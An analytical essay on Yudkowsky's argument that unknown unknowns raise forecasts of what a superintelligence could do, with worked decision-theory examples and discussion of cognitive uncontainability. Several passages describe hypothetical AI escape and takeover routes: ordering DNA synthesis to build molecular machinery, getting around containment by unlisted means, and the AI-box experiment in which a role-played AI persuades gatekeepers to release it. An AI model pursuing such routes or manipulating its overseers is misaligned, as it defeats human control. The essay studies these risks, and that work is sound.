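# "Returns on unknown unknowns" and forecasts of what a superintelligence could do

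## What Yudkowsky argued in 2013

An intelligence explosion, often called FOOM, is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. It would end in a superintelligence, an agent much better than any human at nearly every cognitive task. Forecasting what such an agent could do is difficult because it would presumably think of things that the forecaster has not. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this difficulty in "Returns on Unknown Unknowns", a short section (3.11) of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

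Unknown unknowns are possibilities that a forecaster has not thought of. They differ from possibilities whose odds are uncertain. Someone who doubts that fusion power will ever be cheap, for example, has still thought of it. Yudkowsky argued that unknown unknowns should raise our estimate of what a smarter agent can achieve, because the agent will look for the useful possibilities that humans have missed and pass over the harmful ones. The argument takes up about two pages of a long technical report and is easier to judge alongside the rest of it.

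### Good's thesis and the question of returns

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) started the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge keeps this proviso when quoting the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good declined to speculate about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Section 3.11 builds on much the same idea.

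Yudkowsky treats the intelligence explosion, which Good called unquestionable, as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind gains when it uses its thinking to become a better thinker, whether through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Yudkowsky's blog post *Recursion, Magic* (2008) gives a small example. Suppose an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, works on its own code and gains 20 percent in speed. The faster compiler has time to find a few more improvements, which bring the total gain to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so the gains shrink towards zero and the total never exceeds 25 percent.

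Yudkowsky describes this with the multiplication factor k, which he borrows from nuclear engineering. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction fades if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. The first pile to sustain a reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes.

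Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes for AI in these terms. The first is an "intelligence fizzle", which happens if thinking has only logarithmic returns. An AI that spends w units of work on itself gets back log(w), then log(w + log(w)) after reinvesting, and the sequence levels off almost at once. In the second, k is slightly above one, and AI raises economic growth smoothly, over a period that leaves people some chance to react. In the third, k is far above one, and the first system to reach sustained returns gets far ahead of everyone else. This is the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky expects it chiefly because of evidence from evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to find.

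These arguments were informal, and Yudkowsky presented them that way. In its release notice, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky worked, describes the subject as one of its open problems.

### The debate with Hanson, and the place of section 3.11

Yudkowsky also wrote the report with an opponent in mind, the economist Robin Hanson. In late 2008 the two argued in a long series of blog posts over whether AIs will be able to improve themselves very quickly. The institute later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), and reprinted the report at the end. Yudkowsky announced the report in *New report*, where he called it the compact and, with luck, more coherent successor to that debate.

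Hanson opened with Douglas Engelbart, who saw as early as 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, when it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, was that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and he asked why a small group of AIs should fare better. He preferred to forecast from growth rates that economists can measure, and wanted any new theoretical concept to be shown to work on familiar cases before anyone applied it to the far future. Yudkowsky replied that every measured curve describes progress by human brains of roughly constant design, so the curves should stop holding once the researchers themselves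 get faster or smarter.

Unknown unknowns do about as badly as a concept can by Hanson's standard, since nobody can measure possibilities that nobody has thought of, so it matters how much of Yudkowsky's case depends on them. Section 3 of his report gives the main arguments for a fast explosion in eleven subsections, on topics such as brain size, speed of thought and population. Unknown unknowns come last because, a footnote explains, Yudkowsky meant the whole case to stand without them and gloomily expected critics to claim that it depended on them.

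The separation is not complete. Earlier in the report, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might turn intelligence into physical power. It learns to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertise a 72-hour turnaround, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. A later summary of the scenario adds that the AI might do "something else even more clever", and refers the reader to section 3.11. A human has written down the protein route, so a sceptic can examine each step. A forecast that counts only strategies the forecaster can list is a known-options estimate. Such an estimate leaves out the "something else", and Yudkowsky argues in section 3.11 that this omission skews the estimate in a predictable direction.

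### Centuries and chimpanzees

The section opens with molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things with machines the size of molecules, which people in the nineteenth century did not foresee. In the fuller version of this example in *Recursion, Magic*, Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines, and a few visionaries might have suggested space travel or Charles Babbage's computers. Yudkowsky calls what they would have missed "magic", meaning a capability that earlier people did not imagine, let alone think possible.

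Yudkowsky also argues that people in the twenty-first century can do things that would seem like magic in the eleventh, although a thousand years is not very long, and that humans are incomprehensible to chimpanzees, although their brain designs are not very different. Since such small gaps produced such large differences, he reasons, people should give significant probability to the idea that more speed or better brain algorithms will deliver "damn near anything in terms of capability". He calls the analogy important "albeit dangerous". Some of the danger comes from treating the two comparisons as one piece of evidence.

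People in the eleventh century had essentially the same brains as people today. Elsewhere in the report, Yudkowsky himself attributes the difference between the two periods to time, because discoveries had to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane and the internal combustion engine simultaneously. The comparison therefore supports the claim that minds no better than ours, given enough accumulated knowledge, end up with powers that their ancestors could not have listed.

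An AI could shorten that period. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind running a million times faster than a human would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in just under nine hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar comparison, opening with the claim that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. But the last thousand years also involved experiments, mines, factories and a growing population, and a fast thinker cannot speed up all of those at the same rate. Yudkowsky says the speed of tools and sensors is a possible bottleneck, and adds that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences.

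The chimpanzee comparison concerns the design of the mind, at least in part. In an earlier post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky attributed the gap between the species to "a whole bag of design improvements" to the brain, and the faster pace of history after agriculture to writing and professional specialization. The 2013 report is more careful. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees and, he thinks, much better algorithms. They are also far more numerous and can pass on what they learn, and no single human brain contains the ability to reach the Moon.

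Yudkowsky considers at length the case against attributing most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to brain design. Humans may have crossed a threshold once, when they became able to share knowledge, and gained most of their advantage from that. A superintelligence could not cross the same threshold again, so its lead over humans might be much smaller than the human lead over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replies that such a young species has probably not got 99 percent of the way past any such threshold, and that others are visible ahead, such as the ability to rewrite one's own source code. This is a reasonable judgment about where the burden of proof lies, but it does not settle how large the remaining gains are.

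The comparisons also describe different kinds of surprise. A clever person from the eleventh century could learn how a radio works, given a few years and good teachers, but a chimpanzee could not. The comparison across centuries gives a forecaster reason to expect strategies that are missing from the list. Only the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that the forecaster could not understand some strategies even with an explanation, and that evidence is weaker because shared knowledge accounts for an unknown part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

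Neither comparison yields a rate, and both start from cases already known to have involved enormous surprises. One reader of *Recursion, Magic* objected in the comments that people are poor at predicting which seemingly impossible feats will succeed, so the general record of surprises lends little support to any particular one. An earlier section of Yudkowsky's own report warns at length against forecasting AI by picking a favourite historical parallel, and a version of that objection applies to his argument here. The later steps of section 3.11 rely less on the parallels.

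### Unknown laws and unwanted options

From technology Yudkowsky moves to physics. Humans may not know all the relevant laws, so a future agent might do things that current physics appears to rule out. Two qualifications follow immediately. The fact that the standard theory might be wrong somewhere does not make any particular error probable. And discoveries can bring bad news: the nineteenth century did not know that nothing travels faster than light. (Yudkowsky also counts the absence of visible aliens and time travellers as evidence against some kinds of magic.)

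Yudkowsky argued that unknown possibilities favour the agent, even though they include bad options as well as good ones, because the agent can choose among them. It "will deliberately exploit any laws we do not know" when they help, and it can ignore opportunities that do not. He illustrated this with a financial contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. The true laws of physics might permit investments as bad as that, worse than anything people in the eleventh century could have conceived, but a superintelligence would have no interest in making them.

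The argument depends mostly on this step. It gives a reason for the upward adjustment that does not depend on how chimpanzees differ from humans, and it explains why the adjustment should be larger for a capable agent than for a clumsy one. It assumes that the agent can tell good options from bad ones before committing itself. An agent also cannot decline a new restriction in the laws of physics as it could a bad contract, so it loses any known options that the restriction rules out.

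### Three lessons and a limit

Yudkowsky draws three lessons. The first is that an intelligence explosion might go faster than he expects. The second is that any attempt to set an upper limit on what a smarter agent can do in the real world is "unreliable in a fundamental sense". The third is that humanity probably gets only one chance to build something smarter than itself that cares about what humans care about.

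Some of these lessons follow more directly than others. The lesson about speed applies the argument to self-improvement: an agent looking for ways to become smarter may find shortcuts that no human has considered. The lesson about ceilings reaches furthest, but it concerns the forecaster's method, and an unreliable ceiling can still turn out to be correct. Unknown unknowns make the lesson that there is only one chance more pressing, but establishing it takes further premises, which Yudkowsky supplies elsewhere in his report: that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal, that almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources, and that large enough returns let one project outrun all the others.

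Yudkowsky then writes that thinking about unknown unknowns "adds little further marginal advice", because he "already believed all that". The argument should trouble only people whose plans depend on having correctly bounded what a smarter agent can do. One example would be a plan to contain an AI by blocking every escape route its designers can list. Yudkowsky suspects that such proposals show too little respect for the idea of something "really actually smarter than you", but he admits some unease about an argument that seems impossible to defeat.

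Yudkowsky adds that the prospect of unknown unknowns does not mean anyone should assign probability one to a being slightly smarter than a human taking over the universe in five seconds. The five seconds refer back to an earlier passage of the report about a trick that delivers superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds after its discovery, an example he deliberately made too extreme to believe. The report gives no probabilities for less extreme "impossibilities". Yudkowsky says it is not clear what they should be, and that it is no coincidence that the policy he favours does not depend much on the answer.

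## Why unknown options raise the expected result, and when they do not

Yudkowsky makes the argument in a few sentences and without numbers. Stated in full, it needs four premises:

1. There are options that the forecaster has not listed.
2. The agent can find some of them.
3. The agent can tell good options from bad ones before committing itself.
4. The agent can still use the options that the forecaster did list.

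If all four hold, the known-options estimate is too low on average. The agent takes the better of the best known option and the best new one it has found, so it never does worse than the best known option. If there is any chance that a new option is better, the agent's expected result is higher. The new options do not have to be good on average, because the agent rejects the bad ones. Because of this selection on variance, a wider spread of options raises the expected result.

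### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Yudkowsky. Suppose the best known plan is worth 100, and one hidden option has a value X that is normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 40. An agent that had to choose without seeing X would keep the known plan, since the hidden option is worse on average. An agent that sees X first will switch whenever X is above 100. This happens about 31 percent of the time, and the hidden option is then worth about 126 on average. Otherwise the agent still gets 100, so its expected result is about 107.9.

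The general formula is:

E[max(100, X)] = 100 + s[f(d) − d(1 − F(d))]

Here s is the standard deviation and d = (100 − mean)/s, the number of standard deviations by which the known plan beats the average hidden option. The functions f and F are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, so 1 − F(d) is the probability that the agent switches. In the example, d is 0.5, f(d) is 0.352 and 1 − F(d) is 0.309, so the gain is 40 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 7.9.

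If the standard deviation doubles to 80, the expected result rises to about 122.9, even though the hidden option's average stays the same. Ten independent hidden options, each with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 40, raise it more, to about 142, because the agent can take the best of ten draws.

The gain can also be negligible. If the single hidden option has a mean of 0 instead of 80, the expected result is 100.08. An agent with only a one in ten chance of finding the original hidden option gains 0.8 instead of 7.9, and even that assumes that searching uses no resources. So the premises establish the direction of the correction but not its size. The size depends on how many hidden options there are, how good they are on average and how much they vary, and a forecaster who has not thought of the options has little basis for judging any of these.

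### When the agent misjudges its options

So far the agent has seen the true value of the hidden option, but a real agent would have only an estimate. Suppose the estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 40, as large as the real spread. A high estimate is then partly luck, so a careful agent moves every estimate halfway back towards the mean of 80. It treats an estimate of 120 as 100, and switches only for estimates above 120. Its expected result is about 104, so the noise removes half of the gain.

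An agent that takes its estimates at face value does slightly worse and gets much less than it expects. On average, it expects about 114 and gets about 103.4. When it switches, it expects about 139 and gets about 109.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this kind of disappointment and showed that it arises even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. In the paper's simplest case, three alternatives are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

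The disappointment shrinks when some alternatives really are better than others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the mistake to the original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported. The chooser picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time here, so even someone who usually chooses well will tend to expect too much.

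More options make the curse worse. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the expected disappointment with thirty equally good alternatives is about two standard deviations. In the example with ten hidden options, an agent that believes its noisy estimates expects about 167 and gets about 124, which is still much better than the known plan.

An agent that takes its estimates at face value can also do worse than the known plan. Suppose there is again one hidden option, and the errors have a standard deviation of 80, twice the real spread. This agent then averages about 98.7, less than the 100 it would have got from the known plan. A careful agent averages about 101.2. Its expected result cannot fall below 100, because it can ignore any estimate it does not trust enough.

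The third premise therefore requires that the agent's estimates carry some information and that the agent know how far to trust them. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy, in which the agent adjusts each estimate in light of what was plausible beforehand, as the careful agent does. A superintelligence would presumably know about this remedy, but to apply it, it would have to know roughly how large its errors are. That is hardest to learn in unfamiliar territory, where many of the hidden options are likely to be.

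The curse affects the forecaster too, because a forecaster has usually picked the best known plan by comparing several. If three plans are equally good and the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the one that looks best will look about 8.5 points better than it is, on average. A plan that seems to be worth 100 is then worth about 91.5. If we add the original hidden option and assume the agent's own estimates have no noise, the expected result is about 102.4 instead of 107.9. The known-options estimate of 100 is still too low, but only by about a third as much.

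### Obstacles that nobody listed

A forecaster who misses options will probably miss obstacles too. For example, they might list a plan for an AI to build a factory but overlook that it needs a part nobody can supply. That obstacle rules out a known plan, so the fourth premise, that the known plans stay available, is false.

Ordinary human planning suggests that such omissions are common. The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in the 1970s, is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took more than 55. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average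 of only 49 days.

This evidence applies only partly to forecasts of what a superintelligence could do. Humans write those forecasts and are likely to make the same omissions. But the students were predicting their own work, and a far more capable agent might overcome obstacles that would stop its forecaster. The students' obstacles also only delayed their theses, whereas some obstacles make a plan worthless.

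Suppose the known plan in the example has an unnoticed 30 percent chance of being worth nothing, and the agent finds out whether it works before choosing. Seventy percent of the time, the plan works and the agent expects 107.9, as before. Otherwise it has only the hidden option, which is worth about 80. The overall expected result is 99.6, close to the forecaster's known-options estimate of 100, because the errors from overlooking the hidden option and the plan's possible failure almost exactly cancel. If the agent does not find out in time and still treats the plan as worth 100, its expected result is only about 87.

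How much an obstacle matters depends on how many other options the agent has and on whether the obstacle affects them too. The table gives the expected result in several cases. In each case, the agent learns which options have failed before it chooses, and a failed option is worth nothing.

| Unnoticed obstacles | One hidden option | Ten hidden options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107.9 | 141.7 |
| 30% chance that the known plan fails | 99.6 | 141.7 |
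| 30% chance of failure for every option, independently | 90.7 | 134.1 |
| 30% chance that everything fails together | 75.5 | 99.2 |

Losing the known plan barely lowers the expected result for an agent with ten hidden options, since it would rarely have used that plan anyway. Even if every option can fail, the expected result is still about 134, provided that the failures are independent. A shared obstacle is much more damaging. An AI that loses access to its computers, for example, loses all its plans at once, however many it has. With a 30 percent chance of such an obstacle, the expected result with ten hidden options is about the same as the forecaster's estimate.

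### Fallback plans and cheap tests

A defender of the argument can therefore reply that a superintelligence would have many fallback plans. Yudkowsky makes a related point when he compares an AI with the pile of uranium bricks. If an engineer inserts a rod that absorbs neutrons, the bricks do not push it out or rearrange themselves around it. But a rational agent looks for ways past whatever is blocking it, so it may respond to an obstacle by changing its plan instead of stopping.

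This reply is strong against obstacles that affect only one route, but weaker against those that affect every route. For example, having ten plans gives no protection against losing a laboratory that all ten need. A forecaster cannot easily tell how many of the unlisted obstacles would affect every route.

Small-scale testing is another possible reply. It reduces the noise in an agent's estimate of an option and may reveal an obstacle while the agent can still choose another. In the noisy version of the example, replacing the single estimate with the average of four independent ones halves the error and raises the careful agent's expected result from about 104 to about 106.4. The extra tests are worth running if they lower the result by less than 2.4 in total.

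Tests are faster and less expensive in some fields than in others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics. By the same reasoning, selection on variance should work best for an agent looking for better algorithms, and less well for one that needs to know how a new drug affects people over several years. A plan that works only as a surprise is also hard to test, because a failed trial may warn the people who could stop it.

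### Decision theory with unlisted possibilities

Economists and philosophers study a similar problem, which they call unawareness. Standard decision theory starts from a complete list of possibilities and treats learning as crossing some of them out. It has no obvious way to handle a possibility that was not on the list.

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) prove that, in their model of games, a player who reasons only by deduction cannot believe that there is something they are unaware of. They argue that people can reach this belief by induction instead. Everyone has discovered possibilities they had previously missed and has seen others miss things, so it is reasonable for people to expect that they are still missing some. This expectation weakens as the situation gets simpler. Near the end of a game, a player whose past lists of possibilities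 were complete at that stage may reasonably treat the current list as complete.

Past surprises are a reason to expect more surprises, but the new ones may be good or bad. Grant and Quiggin give an example in which it makes sense to adjust an estimate upwards. A funder can choose a development project with well-understood results or one of several research projects. Judged by the known possibilities alone, every research project is worth less than the development project. The funder sets a limit on how much less and picks the most promising research project within that limit. This rule does better than always choosing development if the unforeseen discoveries are worth more on average than the limit, and if projects that look better beforehand also tend to bring larger discoveries. But the model assumes that discoveries never do harm, and the funder cannot check either condition without knowing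 the possibilities they have missed.

*Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) argues that unknown possibilities should lower the expected result when most surprises are unpleasant, because an analysis that counts only known risks will make poorly understood projects look too good. In the paper's example, a project looks profitable but may carry a severe environmental hazard that is missing from the decision-maker's list of possibilities. A study would reveal the hazard, but it looks like a waste of money to a decision-maker who considers only that list, because none of the expected results would change the decision. The project therefore goes ahead without the study.

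A strict precautionary principle would rule out both the project and the study, because the money spent on the study would be lost if it revealed the hazard. Grant and Quiggin prefer a modified version that permits the study, because the decision-maker can still abandon the project afterwards and lose only the cost of the study. This supports the point about cheap testing, but an agent has to suspect a gap in its list before it sees any reason to test.

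In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) represent unlisted possibilities with a "catch-all", a single entry for whatever the decision-maker suspects is missing, with a probability and a value like any other entry. One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might favour the plan under every listed possibility and still reject it, because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been harmful. But someone choosing whether to go to an arts festival may give the catch-all a positive value, since discovering unfamiliar artists is part of the appeal.

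Steele and Stefánsson also defend a rule they call Awareness Reflection, and a similar rule for preferences. Suppose you expect to become aware of new possibilities without becoming less rational or less informed. Under Awareness Reflection, your present degree of belief in something should equal the average of the degrees of belief you think you may have afterwards, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you break this rule, a bookmaker can offer you a series of bets that each look fair to you but together guarantee a loss. A forecaster who expects a longer list of strategies to raise the estimate of what a superintelligence could do should therefore raise the estimate now. The forecaster cannot learn from the rule what to expect from the longer list.

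Neither paper supports a general correction upwards, and neither discusses section 3.11. Both mostly concern people who are unaware of something relevant to their own choices. Yudkowsky's forecaster predicts the choices of an agent that knows of more than the forecaster does, which makes good surprises more likely to affect the result. The examples also differ in whether people can avoid the unknown thing. Someone at a festival can skip a film that looks dull, but nobody can avoid the side effects of particles that are already in the stratosphere.

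Unknown options give an agent more to choose from, while unknown facts about the world affect it whatever it chooses, so selection on variance applies directly only to options. Steele and Stefánsson concentrate on unknown facts. They suggest initially treating unlisted options the same way, but leave open whether options raise puzzles of their own, since the agent can decide to bring an option about.

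## Strong cognitive uncontainability

Selection on variance explains how an agent gains from options that a forecaster has missed. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, argued that sometimes the forecaster would not see the merit of such an option even if someone showed it to them. He posted this short entry in July 2015, two years after the report on the intelligence explosion, and updated it that December. It appeared on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where he wrote about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

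### Predicting the outcome without the moves

The entry builds on an idea named after Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much smarter character would do.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an undated entry that existed by May 2019, applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict its every move when they built it to play better than they did. If they could have predicted every move, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. But they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to succeed. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being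 unable to predict a smarter agent's moves and being fairly sure that they will serve its goal.

The entry adds a thought experiment about a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the observer has a much better chance of beating RandomBlue. An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one, whereas Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above every alternative, so when it makes an unexpected move, its search has probably found something that the observer missed.

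Deep Blue's programmers could be confident in the outcome because they had chosen its goal, the rules of chess were fixed, and they could watch it play. Someone facing a superintelligence in the outside world might not know its goal or how often it succeeds at similar tasks. According to Arbital, people can still know something about smarter beings. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, for example, could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for.

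### Options that do not fit in one mind

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and on the domain in which the agent acts. In Yudkowsky's example, a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows the program will not knock the board over.

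An agent can be unpredictable without being uncontainable. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random is unpredictable, but an opponent can easily consider all three options.

An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than its observers. It may only have to search where they do not. A program that tries a million random antenna shapes has no understanding of radio, but it might find a bent shape that no engineer would have drawn. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this pattern.

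Greater intelligence may also make no difference within a simple game. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky imagines a computer that gets around this limit by using its transistors as a radio, getting onto the internet and offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. It is then acting in a rich domain, one too complicated for the observer to search exhaustively. Every computer is part of such a domain, so a claim to have contained an agent also depends on having blocked its ways of acting outside the game.

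### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

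At most, this refutes someone who claims to predict every decision in every field. Predicting a single decision is much easier. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move if only one move is legal, and can usually predict that the grandmaster will take an undefended queen. People also make correct predictions without matching the agent's reasoning, for example because the agent has announced its plan or has done the same thing a hundred times.

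A predictor can also run a copy of the system it is trying to predict. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, anyone with a second copy can run it to learn the program's next move in advance, and could beat grandmasters by playing the copy's moves. The person and the copy together play as well as the program, as Yampolskiy's proof requires, but the person has not become any smarter. This method is of little use for deciding whether a superintelligence is safe to run, because running the copy means running a superintelligence.

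Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions better than chance. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects competing superintelligences to follow economic rationality in some respects, and Michael Nielsen, who thinks people can at least rule out some futures. As a rule of thumb, Yampolskiy suggests that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the predictor. But the domain matters at least as much as that difference, since no amount of intelligence makes an agent's play surprising in tic-tac-toe, and the antenna program can surprise engineers far smarter than it.

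Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, but this does not follow. A programmer who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still prove that they will all be legal. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, according to which no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given behaviour. But the theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, especially if its designers wrote it with the proof in mind.

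### The air conditioner

Suppose the agent shows its plan in advance, so the observer no longer has to guess what it will do. A chess novice might understand a brilliant move once someone pointed out the next few replies. In other cases, the observer may not understand the plan because they lack facts about the world.

Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not see the point of a sketch of an air conditioner unless someone explained the machine or switched it on. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. It then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to absorb heat from the room. Someone who does not know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, has no reason to expect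 cold air from the design. In a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky said the design would look no more promising to such people than drawing a mystic pentagram.

Strong cognitive uncontainability means that an observer who sees the winning strategy in advance still does not expect it to work without learning further facts. For example, someone who drew the correct blueprint for a machine by accident would have no reason to build it without those facts.

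The agent does not need to be smarter than the observer here either. Suppose a hacker has discovered an unpublished flaw in a web server and can crash the server by sending a short string of characters. The server's administrator might be just as clever, but would take the string for gibberish because they don't know about the flaw.

The observer also has to judge the strategy in advance. This matters because anyone standing in front of a running air conditioner would soon notice the cold air, whatever they knew about gases. If people can test a strategy safely, they can see that it works without understanding why. Strong uncontainability is a bigger problem when a plan can be tried only once or has harmful effects that appear late.

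### The link to section 3.11

Section 3.11 and the Arbital entry both compare people across centuries, but they draw different conclusions, and either conclusion can hold without the other. Section 3.11 is about how much value hidden options add to what an agent can achieve, while strong uncontainability is about whether humans would recognize such an option if they saw it.

Suppose an AI proves a mathematical conjecture in a way that no mathematician foresaw. A known-options estimate would have understated what the AI could do, but mathematicians can still confirm that the proof works by checking it line by line. Factoring is a simpler example. The factors of a very large number may be extremely hard to find, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying them together.

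Suppose the air conditioner had cooled the house no better than river water. People in the eleventh century would still not have recognized it as a solution, but an agent that knew about it would have gained nothing. In the worked example, the air conditioner would be a hidden option never worth more than 100.

A forecaster might list a strategy and still be unable to recognize that it would work. If the air conditioner's blueprint were in a pile of a hundred useless designs, a forecaster could look at every one and still value the air conditioner at zero. A longer list would not correct that estimate. Consulting more people can help with options that nobody has thought of, but it would help with the air conditioner only if one of them knew the physics.

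### Reasons to expect it

Yampolskiy quotes two general arguments for strong uncontainability from Arbital. One starts from rich domains that people only partly understand, such as human psychology. The mind is complicated and has many unknown pathways, and past discoveries of ways to exploit it have often been surprising. In the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky mentioned optical illusions and flashing images that can trigger epileptic seizures. Such effects make it hard to rule out further surprises, but they are weak evidence that anyone could use a surprise to produce a particular action, such as making a guard unlock a door instead of only disabling the guard with a seizure.

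Yudkowsky also described an experiment in which he played an AI confined to a text chat and another person played a gatekeeper who could let him out. He promised to pay ten dollars if the gatekeeper kept him in for a couple of hours. The gatekeeper let him out. He then repeated the experiment for twenty dollars with someone who thought that not even a superintelligence could say anything persuasive enough, and that person let him out too. Both sides agreed never to reveal what happened in the chats, because Yudkowsky wanted everyone else not to know what he had tried, just as they couldn't know what a real superintelligence would try.

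The experiment is some evidence for ordinary cognitive uncontainability, since at least one gatekeeper had badly misjudged what could persuade him, but it is not evidence for the strong form. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". Because the chats are secret, nobody else can judge whether a gatekeeper who read his arguments beforehand would have expected them to work.

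The other argument is an induction from past centuries, much like the one in section 3.11. No earlier generation knew all the laws of nature, so the present one probably does not either. This does not establish how many useful facts people still lack or in which fields, and Yampolskiy also quotes counterarguments from well-understood chemistry and from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. However, the missing facts need not be laws of physics, since the hacker's string exploits a mistake in a program.

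Both arguments apply more strongly to some domains than to others. No agent is strongly uncontainable in every domain, since anyone can master tic-tac-toe. A superintelligence might have unrecognizable strategies for persuading people but none for turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

### Deutsch and the chimpanzees

The chimpanzee comparison in section 3.11 raised a more extreme possibility, that humans could not understand some strategies even if they were explained. The physicist David Deutsch denies that such strategies exist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any being can.

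Deutsch argues partly by analogy with computing. Any general-purpose computer can run the same programs as any other, given enough time and memory. He thinks that, similarly, a superior mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and that people can make up the difference with machines. On his view, humans are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, so we can learn little about the gap between a superintelligence and humans from the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

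Being able to carry out a computation does not guarantee understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could work through every step of a superintelligence's program by hand and still have no idea why its plan works. But Deutsch's claim still weakens the chimpanzee comparison, because it offers a reason to think humans have already crossed the threshold that matters most.

Strong cognitive uncontainability can hold even if he is right. By his account, people in the eleventh century were universal explainers too, but they would not have recognized the sketch as a solution when they first saw it. People may fail to recognize a solution beforehand even if they can understand it afterwards, and an explanation that takes years doesn't help someone who has to approve or reject a plan the same day.

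### The omnipotence test

If people cannot recognize everything an agent might do, they should hesitate to rely on a list of things it cannot do. Yudkowsky's design rule in Arbital's undated *Omnipotence test for AI safety* is that designers should treat it as a bug if their AI would cause a catastrophe after suddenly gaining knowledge of every fact and the power to bring about any outcome it chose. The rule applies even if they are sure that the AI will never have such power. The entry compares the AI to a rocket whose software would crash and blow up the engines if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

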